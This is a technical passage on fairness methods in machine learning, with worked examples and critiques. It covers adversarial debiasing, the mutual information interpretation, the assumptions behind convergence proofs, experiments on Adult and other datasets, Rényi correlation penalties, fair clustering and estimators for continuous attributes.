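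The projection, which Zhang and colleagues present as a safeguard, also changes the goal of training. Without it, the update follows the gradient of a penalised objective, the prediction loss minus α times the adversary's loss. This objective allows some dependence in return for a large enough gain in accuracy, and training can stop where the two gradient terms cancel, at g = αh. With the projection, they cannot cancel, because what remains of g is at right angles to h, so training stops only where both gradients are zero. If accuracy and fairness conflict, there may be no such point, and the parameters keep moving unless the step size shrinks. So α mainly controls how strongly each step acts against dependence, and does not set the trade-off with accuracy as λ does. A developer who wants to choose the compromise is better off without the projection.

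The formula also removes the overlap between the gradients when that overlap would have raised the adversary's loss. With g = (−0.5, 1), the plain update raises the adversary's loss by 0.75η, while the projected update raises it by only 0.25η.

Many developers use gradient reversal, which performs the plain update. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, designed it so that image classifiers trained on one kind of picture would work on another. They added a layer between the features and the adversary. The layer passes values forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Standard training software can then update both models in a single pass, changing the adversary to lower its loss and the features to raise it. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because an untrained adversary's gradients are mostly noise.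 Their schedule reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

### The adversary's loss as mutual information

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, worked out what the adversary measures. They wanted classifiers for particle physics whose output would not depend on uncertain experimental conditions, which is the same mathematical problem as parity. The argument has four steps:

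1. For any given prediction, the adversary's cross-entropy is lowest when it reports the true probability of each group among people with that prediction.
2. The average loss of this best adversary is the conditional entropy H(S|Ŷ), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the prediction is known.
3. Mutual information is the uncertainty that the prediction removes: I(Ŷ; S) = H(S) − H(S|Ŷ).
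4. Subtracting λ times the best adversary's loss from the prediction loss therefore gives

loss(θ) − λ H(S|Ŷ) = loss(θ) + λ I(Ŷ; S) − λ H(S)

The last term depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it has no effect on training. A plain update against a perfect adversary is therefore equivalent to training with a mutual information penalty of weight λ.

For the bank's decisions, the best adversary gives group A a probability of 0.6 if the bank approved the applicant and 0.4 if it did not. Its loss is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats. Without seeing the decision, its loss would be ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The difference is 0.020 nats, the mutual information from the previous section.

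For equalised odds, the same steps give I(Ŷ; S | Y), the information the prediction adds about the group once the label is known. The baseline becomes H(S|Y). In the bank's unequal-repayment case, where equalised odds holds exactly, that baseline is 0.607 nats. A developer who compared the adversary's loss with 0.693 would wrongly conclude that the predictions were unfair.

Unequal group sizes also change the loss an adversary would get by chance. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, therefore compared the adversary's loss with the entropy of the group shares. In one data set this entropy was 0.536 nats, which corresponds to a minority of about 23%. At λ = 1 the adversary's loss ended within 0.005 nats of chance. A broken adversary could have produced the same result, so the audit lowered λ to 0.1 and confirmed that the adversary could then learn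 something about the group for some of the models.

The derivation requires the best possible adversary, because any other has a higher loss, and H(S) minus that loss understates the mutual information. In the two-score case, a flexible adversary identifies every applicant's group, and the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.693λ. If the adversary is instead a logistic regression on the score alone, its predicted probability of group A can only rise or only fall as the score increases. Neither lowers the loss here, because group A's score lies midway between group B's two. The adversary's best loss is therefore 0.693 and the penalty is zero, as it would be if the developer compared only the groups' average scores.

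An adversary can also be weak because the predictor changes faster than the adversary can learn. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to guess the author's race, which the data set's creators had inferred from location and wording. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same data, and it guessed race correctly 56.0% of the time. The new classifier guesses a given race 12 percentage points more often for one group than for the other, so anyone who reused the network's features could produce a parity gap at least that large.

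Without adversarial training the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all of it. Similarly, in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's guesses grew steadily worse during training, but a plain logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered much of the information.

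### What the proofs assume

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. The first assumes that the adversary's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's parameters and concave (dome-shaped) in the predictor's, and that some setting of the predictor gives everyone the same output. Under these assumptions, if both models converge, the adversary gains nothing from seeing the predictions. The second proposition is that if the adversary is the best possible and its loss equals H(S), parity holds, because any dependence would bring the loss below H(S). The third is the equivalent result for equalised odds, and its proof uses the same argument with H(S|Y).

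The convexity condition holds for a logistic regression adversary but not for a network with a hidden layer. Swapping two hidden units gives the network different weights with the same loss. The weights halfway between the two versions usually have a higher loss, which a convex loss would not allow.

The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is concave in the predictor's parameters, but this fails even for very simple models. If the prediction is a weighted sum of features and the adversary is a logistic regression on that sum, the loss is convex in those parameters. The proof uses concavity to show that an unfair predictor can always raise the adversary's loss by moving towards a constant output. Without concavity, the first small step in that direction may lower the loss, and training can get stuck with an unfair predictor.

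Zhang and colleagues concede that most uses of neural networks violate these assumptions, but say that no proof would be possible without them. They also assume convergence, which they say is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice. Louppe and colleagues likewise have no proof that their procedure converges when the adversary takes a limited number of steps between updates to the classifier. *FairITR* (2026), which applies an adversary to rules for choosing treatments, proves independence, but only at the global optimum of the game.

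The second and third propositions extend to simpler adversaries, but with a weaker guarantee. If the adversary is a linear regression, successful training guarantees only that the predictions have no linear relationship with the group (given the label, for equalised odds).

### The toy model and the income experiment

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. Each person belongs to group r = 0 or r = 1 with equal probability and has a hidden quality v, drawn from a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. The model's inputs are r and a noisy measurement u of v. The label is positive if a second noisy measurement of v is above zero.

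Ordinary logistic regression produced roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ turns the sum into a probability. Training against a second logistic regression as the adversary, with parity as the condition, produced about σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The negative weight on the group cancels its effect on u, since u − r has the same distribution in both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model would approve 50% of one group and 92% of the other, although the labels are positive for 50% and 76%, respectively. The second model would approve 76% of both groups.

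The main experiment used the Adult data, with equalised odds between men and women as the goal. The predictor was a logistic regression. The adversary was a similar model with an extra parameter that could sharpen a probability into something close to a yes-or-no decision, so that it could detect unequal decisions as well as unequal scores. On the 16,281 people in the test set, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The results for each sex were:

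| | Women, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, predicted high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High income, predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low income, predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low income, predicted low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
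| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Predicted high in all | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The method nearly achieved its goal, reducing the gap in true positive rates from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1 and the gap in false positive rates from 6.7 to 0.5. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant.

The parity gap fell from 17 points to about 10. Even exact equalised odds would leave a gap of about 9 points at a true positive rate of about 56% and a false positive rate of about 7%, because the shares of men and women with high incomes differ by 19 points.

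Suppose a lender approved everyone the model predicted would have a high income. Correct approvals would rise from 325 to 327 for women and fall from 2,062 to 1,840 for men. The gap in true positive rates closed, almost entirely because the men's rate fell. The lender would approve 195 more women, but 193 of them would have low incomes. The share of approved women who really had high incomes would drop from 73% to 51%, while the share among approved men would rise from 75% to 78%. If the approvals left people with debts they could not repay, the women would hardly have benefited.

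Zhang and colleagues trained one model with the adversary and one without, so their experiment does not show how much the results vary between runs. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the variation can be large. When they ran adversarial debiasing on the same data, the parity gap was 16.3 ± 7.5 points, compared with 16.5 points for ordinary training.

### Why training is unstable

Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy". With badly chosen settings, training quickly diverged. Their first models on the Adult data were also closer to parity than to equalised odds, which they attribute to local minima. The adversary's design may have contributed. In its formula, as printed, the label appears only multiplied by the prediction, so the adversary can't use the label on its own. Training may therefore have penalised the predictor for tracking the label at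 all, much as a parity penalty would.

They addressed this by increasing α over time. They set α = √t at step t, so it reached 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000. To prevent divergence, they also shrank the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t, so the updates against the adversary still got smaller, but more slowly than the updates towards accuracy. The schedule suits a developer who wants to meet the condition as exactly as possible, but it doesn't help in choosing a compromise, because α keeps increasing.

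A model with two numbers shows how adversarial training can fail to converge. Let w be how strongly the predictions reveal the group and u be how heavily the adversary relies on them, and let the penalty be w × u. At each step, with step size η, the program subtracts ηu from w to lower the penalty and adds ηw to u to raise it. The only resting point is w = u = 0, where the predictions reveal nothing. If the program updates both numbers at once, the pair spirals outwards, and at η = 0.1 its distance from zero grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If the program updates them in turn, the pair circles zero without converging to it. The curvature of real losses can damp these cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to.

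Training also suffers when the adversary is too strong or too weak. Edwards and Storkey found that a very accurate adversary gives the other model weak gradients, while a poor one gives it uninformative ones. They updated the two models in turn, and also tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the other model when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%. Pausing sometimes improved results. Increasing the penalty weight λ does not solve the problem. When Elazar and Goldberg raised it above 5, accuracy on the main task never exceeded chance level (50%).

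### Attempts at a steadier method

*Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods* (2017) proposes a fix that updates one model, extends that update by the same distance again, and then updates the other model against the extended position. In the two-number example, this makes the values spiral inward instead of circling endlessly. The paper tests the method on a network that had to tell even digits from odd ones while ignoring noise that was more common in the odd images. The method made hardly any difference at a low learning rate, but at the default rate of Adam, a widely used training algorithm, training was unstable without it.

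Other researchers have adjusted the training schedule or the models. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) combines a dampened interaction between the two models with features learned in stacked stages. It warns that a stronger adversary may still find what a weak one missed, and proposes training against a series of increasingly strong ones. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes training the classifier and adversary separately first, then together, with a λ that adapts during training. It also compares training algorithms, since the choice affects stability.

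*A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SPACO, an algorithm for adversarial problems in which a constraint links the two models. SPACO updates each model once per step. Its convergence proof drops the unrealistic assumption about the predictor, whose loss can have any smooth shape. The proof still needs the condition on the adversary, which a logistic regression meets but a network with hidden layers does not. It guarantees convergence only to a point where small changes bring no improvement, and such a point may still be unfair.

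In *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes* (Sohn, Song and Lin, 2024), the second network instead receives a prediction and a value of the sensitive attribute, and has to tell whether the two belong to the same person or the program drew the attribute at random from the data. If predictions and attributes are independent, the real and random pairs have the same distribution. The penalty is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between the distributions of real and random pairs. For the bank's decisions, the penalty is 0.010, half the mutual information.

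Because this adversary takes the attribute as an input instead of predicting it, the attribute can be an age, a category or a mixture of several attributes. An ordinary adversary would have to model the whole distribution of ages at each score. Louppe and colleagues used a mixture of five bell curves for a similar purpose. For equalised odds, Sohn and colleagues also give the adversary the label, and weight the random pairs to correct for the relationship between the label and the attribute. Training is still a contest between two networks, so it can be unstable.

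*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) describes a method that uses kernel ridge regression as the adversary. Kernel ridge regression fits curved relationships and has an exact solution, so the program can compute the best adversary of that type directly instead of training it step by step. This adversary cannot fall behind as the features change, as the one in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment probably did. It still detects only the relationships that its kernel can represent, and the developer has to choose that kernel in advance.

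## Penalising Rényi correlation

An adversary that learns step by step may be too weak or too slow to find the remaining dependence. Penalising Rényi correlation also requires searching for whatever best reveals the group, but if the predictions and the groups fall into a few categories, the training program can find the exact answer at every step.

The Rényi correlation between the prediction Ŷ and the sensitive attribute S is the largest Pearson correlation that anyone could obtain by transforming the two variables:

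ρ_R(Ŷ, S) = sup over f and g of E[ f(Ŷ) g(S) ]

Here f(Ŷ) and g(S) must each have mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the expected product a Pearson correlation. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that this product cannot exceed for any choice of f and g. Many papers call Rényi correlation "HGR correlation", after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, who developed the idea between 1935 and 1959.

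The transformations reveal dependence that plain correlation misses. In the bank's age example, approval rates are 30%, 70% and 30% at ages 20, 40 and 60, and the covariance is zero. If g gives one value to age 40 and another to the other two ages, the correlation rises to its maximum of 0.38. In the two-score case, group A always scores 0.5 and group B scores 0.2 or 0.8. Here f can separate 0.5 from the other scores and g can separate the two groups, which makes the transformed variables identical and the Rényi correlation 1.

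### Why zero means independence

If Ŷ and S are independent, the expected product of f(Ŷ) and g(S) is the product of their means, which is zero for every f and g. If they are dependent, some set of predictions and some set of attribute values occur together more or less often than they would if Ŷ and S were independent. Let f be 1 for predictions in the first set and 0 otherwise, and let g do the same for the second set. Then f(Ŷ) and g(S) have non-zero covariance, so standardising them to mean 0 and variance 1, and reversing the sign of one if necessary, gives a positive correlation. The supremum is therefore zero only when Ŷ and S are independent.

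A low value is informative too. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, prove that applying a function to one of the variables can never raise the Rényi correlation, because any function of the result is also a function of the original. They use this to argue that making a whole data set independent of the group, instead of only the predictions, can sacrifice accuracy needlessly. For a bank, it means that no decision based on a score can have a higher Rényi correlation with the group than the score itself. For two groups, that limits the parity gap at every threshold:

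parity gap ≤ ρ_R(score, S) / (2√(π(1 − π)))

where π is one group's share of applicants. If the score's correlation with the group is 0.05, the gap is at most 5 points for equal groups and about 8 points when one group makes up 10% of applicants.

The Rényi correlation measures only the strongest link between two variables, so it can equal 1 even when that link concerns few people. Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a third group and they alone receive a score of exactly 0.37, while the model treats the other two groups identically. The Rényi correlation is 1, because a function of the group and a function of the score match perfectly, but the mutual information is only 0.056 nats.

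### Calculating it from a table

If Ŷ and S each take a limited number of values, there is no need to search through functions. A theorem that Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1975 gives the answer from the matrix Q, which has one row per prediction and one column per group:

qᵢⱼ = P(Ŷ = i, S = j) / √( P(Ŷ = i) P(S = j) )

The Rényi correlation is the second-largest singular value of Q. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in its main directions. If u has entries f(i)√P(Ŷ = i) and v has entries g(j)√P(S = j), the expected product of f and g is uᵀQv, and the variance-1 condition gives u and v length 1. The largest singular value is always 1 and comes from constant functions, which carry no information about dependence. The mean-0 condition excludes them by keeping u and v at right angles to the constant functions' vectors, so the maximum of uᵀQv is the second-largest singular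 value.

Take three groups of equal size, of which the bank approves 60%, 50% and 40%. Half of all applicants are approved. The entry for approved members of the first group is 0.2 / √(0.5 × 1/3) = 0.490, and the full matrix is:

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.490 | 0.408 | 0.327 |
| Rejected | 0.327 | 0.408 | 0.490 |

Multiplying Q by its transpose gives a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.513 on the diagonal and 0.487 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of Q, are 0.513 + 0.487 = 1 and 0.513 − 0.487 ≈ 0.0267 (calculated from the unrounded entries). The Rényi correlation is therefore √0.0267, or about 0.16.

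For yes-or-no decisions, the squared correlation equals the variance of the groups' approval rates, weighted by group size, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall approval rate. Here the variance is (0.1² + 0 + 0.1²)/3 = 0.00667, and dividing it by 0.25 gives 0.0267 again. With only two groups, this is the squared Pearson correlation between decision and group. So Rényi correlation adds something new only if there are more than two groups, more than two possible predictions, or a numerical score or attribute.

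With more categories, Q has additional singular values, which measure dependence that the best pair of functions does not capture. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the definition to include them by using several pairs of functions.

### Training with the exact solution

Sina Baharlouei and colleagues built a training method on this theorem in *Rényi Fair Inference*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2020. Their objective adds the squared correlation to the loss:

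minimise over θ: loss(θ) + λ ρ_R²(Ŷ, S)

Since the correlation is itself a maximum, this is a min-max problem, in which θ lowers the objective and the functions f and g raise it. That is the structure of adversarial debiasing, but with f and g in place of a second network. For discrete attributes, Baharlouei and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Estimate Q from the model's soft predictions. The share of group j that receives outcome i is the average probability the model gives to i in that group.
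2. Find v, the singular vector that belongs to the second singular value of Q. It contains the best function g for the current model.
3. Keep v fixed and move θ a small step in the direction that lowers loss(θ) + λ vᵀQᵀQv.

To protect two yes-or-no attributes at once, the developer combines them into one attribute with four values and uses the same algorithm. For equalised odds, Baharlouei and colleagues compute the correlation within each value of the label, then add up the squares without weighting them, so a label value that applies to 5% of people counts as much as one that applies to 95%.

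The first step treats Ŷ as an outcome drawn at random with the model's probabilities, so Q depends only on the average prediction in each group. Baharlouei and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. In the two-score case the penalty is zero, as it is with the prejudice remover, even though the Rényi correlation between score and group is 1, because the algorithm calculates the correlation between the randomly drawn decision and group. A developer who needs parity at every threshold has to sort the scores into bins or use one of the estimators for continuous variables.

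### Two groups: an adversary with a formula

If S has only two values, 0 and 1, finding the correlation reduces to a regression. Baharlouei and colleagues prove that

ρ_R = √( 1 − γ / (P(S = 1) P(S = 0)) )

where γ is the lowest mean squared error with which anyone can guess S − ½ from the prediction. The guess is one number wᵢ for each possible prediction i. The fraction compares the error of this guess with the error of a guess made without seeing the prediction.

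In the bank example, the two groups are equal in size, their approval rates are 60% and 40%, and S = 1 for group A. Group A makes up 60% of approved applicants, so the best guess of S − 0.5 is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for them and −0.1 for rejected applicants. The remaining error is γ = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 without the decision. The formula gives √(1 − 0.24/0.25) = √0.04 = 0.2, which equals the Pearson correlation, as it must for two groups.

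The training objective becomes

min over θ, max over w: loss(θ) + λ Σᵢ [ wᵢ (P(Ŷ = i, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = i, S = 0)) − wᵢ² P(Ŷ = i) ]

For fixed θ the sum is quadratic in each wᵢ, with a single peak at

wᵢ = ( P(Ŷ = i, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = i, S = 0) ) / ( 2 P(Ŷ = i) )

For approvals this is (0.3 − 0.2) / (2 × 0.5) = 0.1, as before. The program computes the weights w from this formula, takes one gradient step in θ, and repeats. When w maximises the penalty, the gradient in θ with w held fixed equals the gradient of the whole penalised objective, so this is ordinary gradient descent. The updates to w and θ cannot cycle, because w always has its best value when θ moves.

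Developers need a larger λ in the two-group algorithm than in the general one to get the same penalty. Baharlouei and colleagues dropped constants to simplify the two-group objective, so it penalises π(1 − π) ρ_R² rather than ρ_R², where π is again one group's share. For the bank, that is 0.01 instead of 0.04, so a weight of 4 in the two-group algorithm matches a weight of 1 in the general one. If one group makes up 10% of the data, the matching weight is about 11.

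### What the convergence proofs promise

Baharlouei and colleagues bound the number of steps each algorithm needs in the worst case. The algorithm for two groups reaches a point where the gradient is no larger than a tolerance ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The general algorithm needs a number proportional to 1/ε⁴, and the tolerance applies to the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective. Making the tolerance ten times smaller raises the bound by a factor of 100 for two groups and 10,000 in general.

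The general case is harder because the best function g can change abruptly. If the second and third singular values of Q are nearly equal, a tiny change in θ can swap their order, and the objective has a kink where they cross. This cannot happen with yes-or-no decisions, since Q then has only two singular values.

No method that uses only gradients can improve on the 1/ε² rate for smooth, non-convex problems in general. Baharlouei and colleagues conclude that the penalty adds a negligible burden to training. Their conclusion is fair for the rate, but the penalty may still multiply the number of steps by a constant.

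A stationary point is one where the gradient is near zero, so no small change in θ lowers the objective by more than a negligible amount relative to the size of the change. It may be the best model, a worse model whose neighbours are worse still, or a saddle, from which a larger move in the right direction would help. It may also be unfair, since the same theorem applies with λ = 0, which gives an ordinary unfair classifier. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation at the end of training. The guarantee is still stronger than the one for adversarial debiasing, which requires a loss that is concave in the predictor's parameters. Here the predictor can be a neural network, provided its loss is smooth.

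The two-group proof also assumes that the total probability of each outcome never falls below a fixed positive number. This matters when a heavy penalty pushes a model towards rejecting everyone, because the denominator of wᵢ for approvals is then close to zero. Both proofs assume that each step uses the whole data set. A small batch gives a distorted estimate of the correlation, a problem that Lowy and colleagues later addressed with ERMI.

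### Results on Adult, Bank and German Credit

Baharlouei and colleagues first trained logistic regressions on the Adult census data to achieve equal opportunity between men and women. As they raised λ from 0 to 1,000, the gap in true positive rates approached zero, and training and test error rose slightly. At any given gap, their classifier was more accurate than four earlier methods, including Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting decisions and a penalty on covariance.

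They then compared Rényi correlation with Pearson correlation and HSIC under demographic parity. For a single two-valued attribute, they measured fairness by the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one, which the four-fifths rule requires to be at least 80%. On Adult, the ratio was 31.5% for a logistic regression without sex as an input. The Bank dataset contains records of a Portuguese bank's customers and is used to predict who will open a term deposit. There, the ratio was 70.8% for a model without marital status as an input. For Adult with sex and race together, and for German Credit with sex and marital status, they instead used the largest parity gap between any two of the combined groups.

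The Rényi penalty reduced accuracy less than the Pearson and HSIC penalties did, especially at high levels of fairness. Raising λ beyond a certain level made the models no fairer with the Pearson and HSIC penalties, but continued to improve fairness with the Rényi penalty. This limit on Pearson and HSIC was clearest in the tests with combined groups.

Baharlouei and colleagues attribute the limit to non-linear dependence, which they say neither rival method can detect. This explanation is convincing for the combined groups. If a program numbers four groups from 0 to 3, the correlation with that number can be zero even though approval rates differ, as it was with age. The explanation is less convincing for a single two-valued attribute, because their penalty and a Pearson penalty on the same predictions are both zero whenever the two groups have equal average predictions. The difference in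 results probably came from how they applied the Pearson penalty. The earlier work they cite for it used the distance from the decision boundary, and equal average distances do not imply equal average probabilities.

For HSIC, the explanation depends on the kernel. Baharlouei and colleagues acknowledge that universal kernels, such as the Gaussian, would ease the problem, but reject them as requiring too much computation, although the computation is modest for a batch of a few hundred people.

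German Credit is also too small for fine comparisons. It covers 1,000 customers, with only 200 in the test set. Even with two groups of 100 people and a true approval rate of 70% in both, the measured gap would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points from chance alone. With four groups, it would be noisier.

One further test used a small neural network, with 12 hidden units, on Adult:

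| | Ratio of approval rates | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.49% | 85.33% | 731 seconds |
| Rényi penalty | 80.42% | 83.34% | 915 seconds |

The penalised network just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but it is two points less accurate than the unpenalised network and takes 25% longer to train. It was trained in batches of 128 people, so the convergence proofs do not cover it. The unpenalised network's ratio matches that of the logistic regression without sex to two decimal places, which suggests that one of the figures may have been copied by mistake.

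### Fair clustering

The same penalty works without labels. K-means clustering divides people into K clusters and places a centre in each, so that the total squared distance between people and their centres is as small as possible. A company might use it to segment customers. Baharlouei and colleagues call the result fair if every cluster has the same proportions of each group, so that knowing a person's cluster doesn't help predict their group.

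For two groups, let s be 1 for members of the privileged group and 0 for everyone else, and let w_k be the privileged group's share of cluster k. Ordinary K-means assigns each person to the nearest centre. The fair version assigns the person to the cluster with the lowest value of

(squared distance to centre k) − λ(w_k − s)²

The second term favours clusters in which a person's own group is scarce, by subtracting more from the squared distance to their centres. Suppose λ = 1 and the privileged group makes up 80% of one cluster and 30% of another. For a privileged person, the term subtracts 0.04 for the first cluster and 0.49 for the second, so that person joins the second unless its centre is more than 0.45 further away in squared distance. For someone outside the privileged group, the term subtracts 0.64 and 0.09, which favours the first cluster.

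The program has to update the shares after assigning each point. Baharlouei and colleagues show why with four points on a line, at −5, −4, 4 and 5, where the first two belong to the privileged group. The clusters start out completely separated by group. If λ is large and the program reassigns all four points before updating the shares, each point moves to the other cluster. This leaves the groups just as separated, and the next round moves all four points back.

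They tested the method with 14 clusters on the Adult and Bank data. The clusters' shares converged quickly as λ increased, and the loss rose little up to λ = 0.005. Exactly equal shares required a λ of at least 1, which raised the loss drastically. The method does not need the separate preparation step that several earlier fair-clustering methods use.

### Age and other continuous attributes

Witsenhausen's theorem applies to a table, and an attribute such as age has no natural columns. A developer can sort ages into bins, but the bins can hide the dependence. Suppose the bank approves 20% of 20-year-olds, 80% of 40-year-olds and 50% of 60-year-olds, with equal numbers of applicants at each age. If the bins are under 50 and over 50, the approval rate is 50% in both, so a penalty on the binned attribute is zero even though the Rényi correlation between approval and age is 0.49.

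Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) observed this in practice in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*. They split age at the median in the Adult data and applied three methods designed for two groups. Past a certain point, these methods stopped reducing the differences in predictions across the full range of ages. Race can raise the same difficulty. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025) point out in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* that social scientists often record race as a percentage of a community's population, and that fairness researchers then cut these percentages into categories for convenience.

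Rényi correlation is defined for continuous attributes, but it is hard to estimate from a sample. If no two people in the sample have the same age in days, g can map each age to the score of the one person who has it. Then g(S) equals the score for everyone, and the sample correlation is 1 even if age and score are unrelated. Every estimator must therefore restrict f and g enough to avoid fitting noise, while still allowing enough functions to detect real dependence.

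Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed the first Rényi penalty of this kind. They estimate the joint distribution with kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps up. Evaluating the estimate on a grid again gives a matrix Q. They penalise the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals, rather than the second singular value itself. This divergence is the sum of the squares of all the singular values after the first, so it is an upper bound on the squared correlation. For yes-or-no decisions the sum has a single term, so the bound is exact. If three groups each received their own distinct score, the squared correlation would be 1 and the bound would be 2. The bound is smooth enough for gradient training and can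 be estimated on batches.

*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2019) avoids the grid and the bound by using one neural network for f and another for g. The networks learn to maximise the correlation between their outputs, while the predictor learns to reduce it. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) applies a Rényi penalty to the features inside a network, also for continuous attributes. Using neural networks requires no assumption about the shape of f and g, but it brings back adversarial training, and the networks are flexible enough to fit noise.

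### Polynomials in place of networks

*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) restricts f and g to polynomials. The developer chooses the degrees, and the program finds the coefficients that give the highest correlation. With degree 1 on both sides, this is the absolute Pearson correlation. Raising either degree never lowers the correlation. In the bank's example with ages 20, 40 and 60, degree 2 for age is enough to reach the full correlation of 0.38, because a quadratic can take any three values at those ages. On three real data sets, Giuliani and Lombardi found little improvement beyond degree 3.

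Finding both polynomials at once is a least-squares problem with a constraint. A faster version leaves one variable unchanged and fits a polynomial in the other to it, then swaps their roles and takes the larger correlation. Each fit is an ordinary regression, and the calculation is almost 100 times as fast. But this version finds only relationships in which one variable is roughly a function of the other.

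Giuliani and Lombardi tested the estimators on artificial data, for which they knew the best transformations. They generated points from fixed curves and added varying amounts of noise:

- The neural estimator of Grari and colleagues exceeded the true correlation when the points formed a circle. Its functions f and g were erratic, and the correlation did not hold up on new points from the same distribution. Its results also fluctuated strongly across 30 random seeds.
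- Mary and colleagues' estimator often fell below the true correlation. This may seem odd for an upper bound, but the bound applies to the smoothed distribution, and smoothing can blur dependence away.
- The two-polynomial estimator, with degree 5, was close to the truth except for the curve y = sin(x²), which has too many bends for such a low degree. It gives the same answer every time for the same data.
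- The fast version was the quickest of all, but missed the circle.

They then used three of the estimators to train neural networks. The penalty was λ × max(0, correlation − τ), which is zero until the correlation exceeds a limit τ, and the program adjusted λ automatically. The sensitive attributes were average income for predicting child poverty in US census data, the white share of the population for predicting violent crime in US communities, and age for predicting high incomes on Adult. These are the averages on held-out data over five splits:

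| Data and limit | Estimator | Prediction score | Correlation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 0.4 | No penalty | 0.69 | – | 32 seconds |
| | Two polynomials | 0.20 | 0.36 | 70 seconds |
| | Fast polynomial | 0.22 | 0.36 | 38 seconds |
| | Neural | 0.19 | 0.35 | 88 seconds |
| Communities, 0.3 | No penalty | 0.52 | – | 6 seconds |
| | Two polynomials | 0.27 | 0.37 | 39 seconds |
| | Fast polynomial | 0.27 | 0.36 | 12 seconds |
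| | Neural | 0.28 | 0.46 | 60 seconds |
| Adult, 0.2 | No penalty | 0.91 | – | 15 seconds |
| | Two polynomials | 0.88 | 0.19 | 57 seconds |
| | Fast polynomial | 0.87 | 0.20 | 22 seconds |
| | Neural | 0.88 | 0.20 | 73 seconds |

For Census and Communities, the score is the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains. For Adult, it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner.

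The fast version added only 6 or 7 seconds to training, and the two-polynomial version took 20% to 35% less time than the neural one. Prediction scores hardly differed between the estimators. Giuliani and Lombardi say that the neural penalty often did slightly worse, but the differences are smaller than the variation between splits. The loss in prediction scores from enforcing fairness varied far more between data sets than between estimators, from a few points on Adult to most of the model's explanatory power on Census.

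On Communities, every penalised model met the limit of 0.3 on its training data but exceeded it on new data. The model trained with the neural estimator exceeded it most, at 0.46. The predictor had also overfitted, since without a penalty it explained all the variation in the training data but only about half in the new data. The correlations in the table are not strictly comparable, because each comes from the estimator used to train that model.

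A polynomial estimate of zero shows only that no polynomials up to the chosen degrees are correlated, so the method gives up the guarantee of independence in return for stability. A few months earlier, Kong and colleagues said that no accurate way to estimate Rényi correlation for continuous attributes was known. The polynomial method does not change this, because it is accurate only if the true relationship is simple enough. Kong and colleagues also found that their method outperformed Mary and colleagues' penalty on Adult and on the crime data. Liu and colleagues have since used a neural Rényi penalty as a baseline for their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty.

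## Training on small batches of data

The convergence proofs for the Rényi penalty assume that every training step uses the whole data set. Large models rarely train that way, because a graphics processor's memory can hold data on only a few dozen or a few hundred people at once. Instead, each step draws a small random batch and updates θ from that batch alone. Small batches also save time. On a set of 60,000 images, Lowy and colleagues found that batches of 512 made each step about 100 times as fast and the whole training about 40 times as fast.

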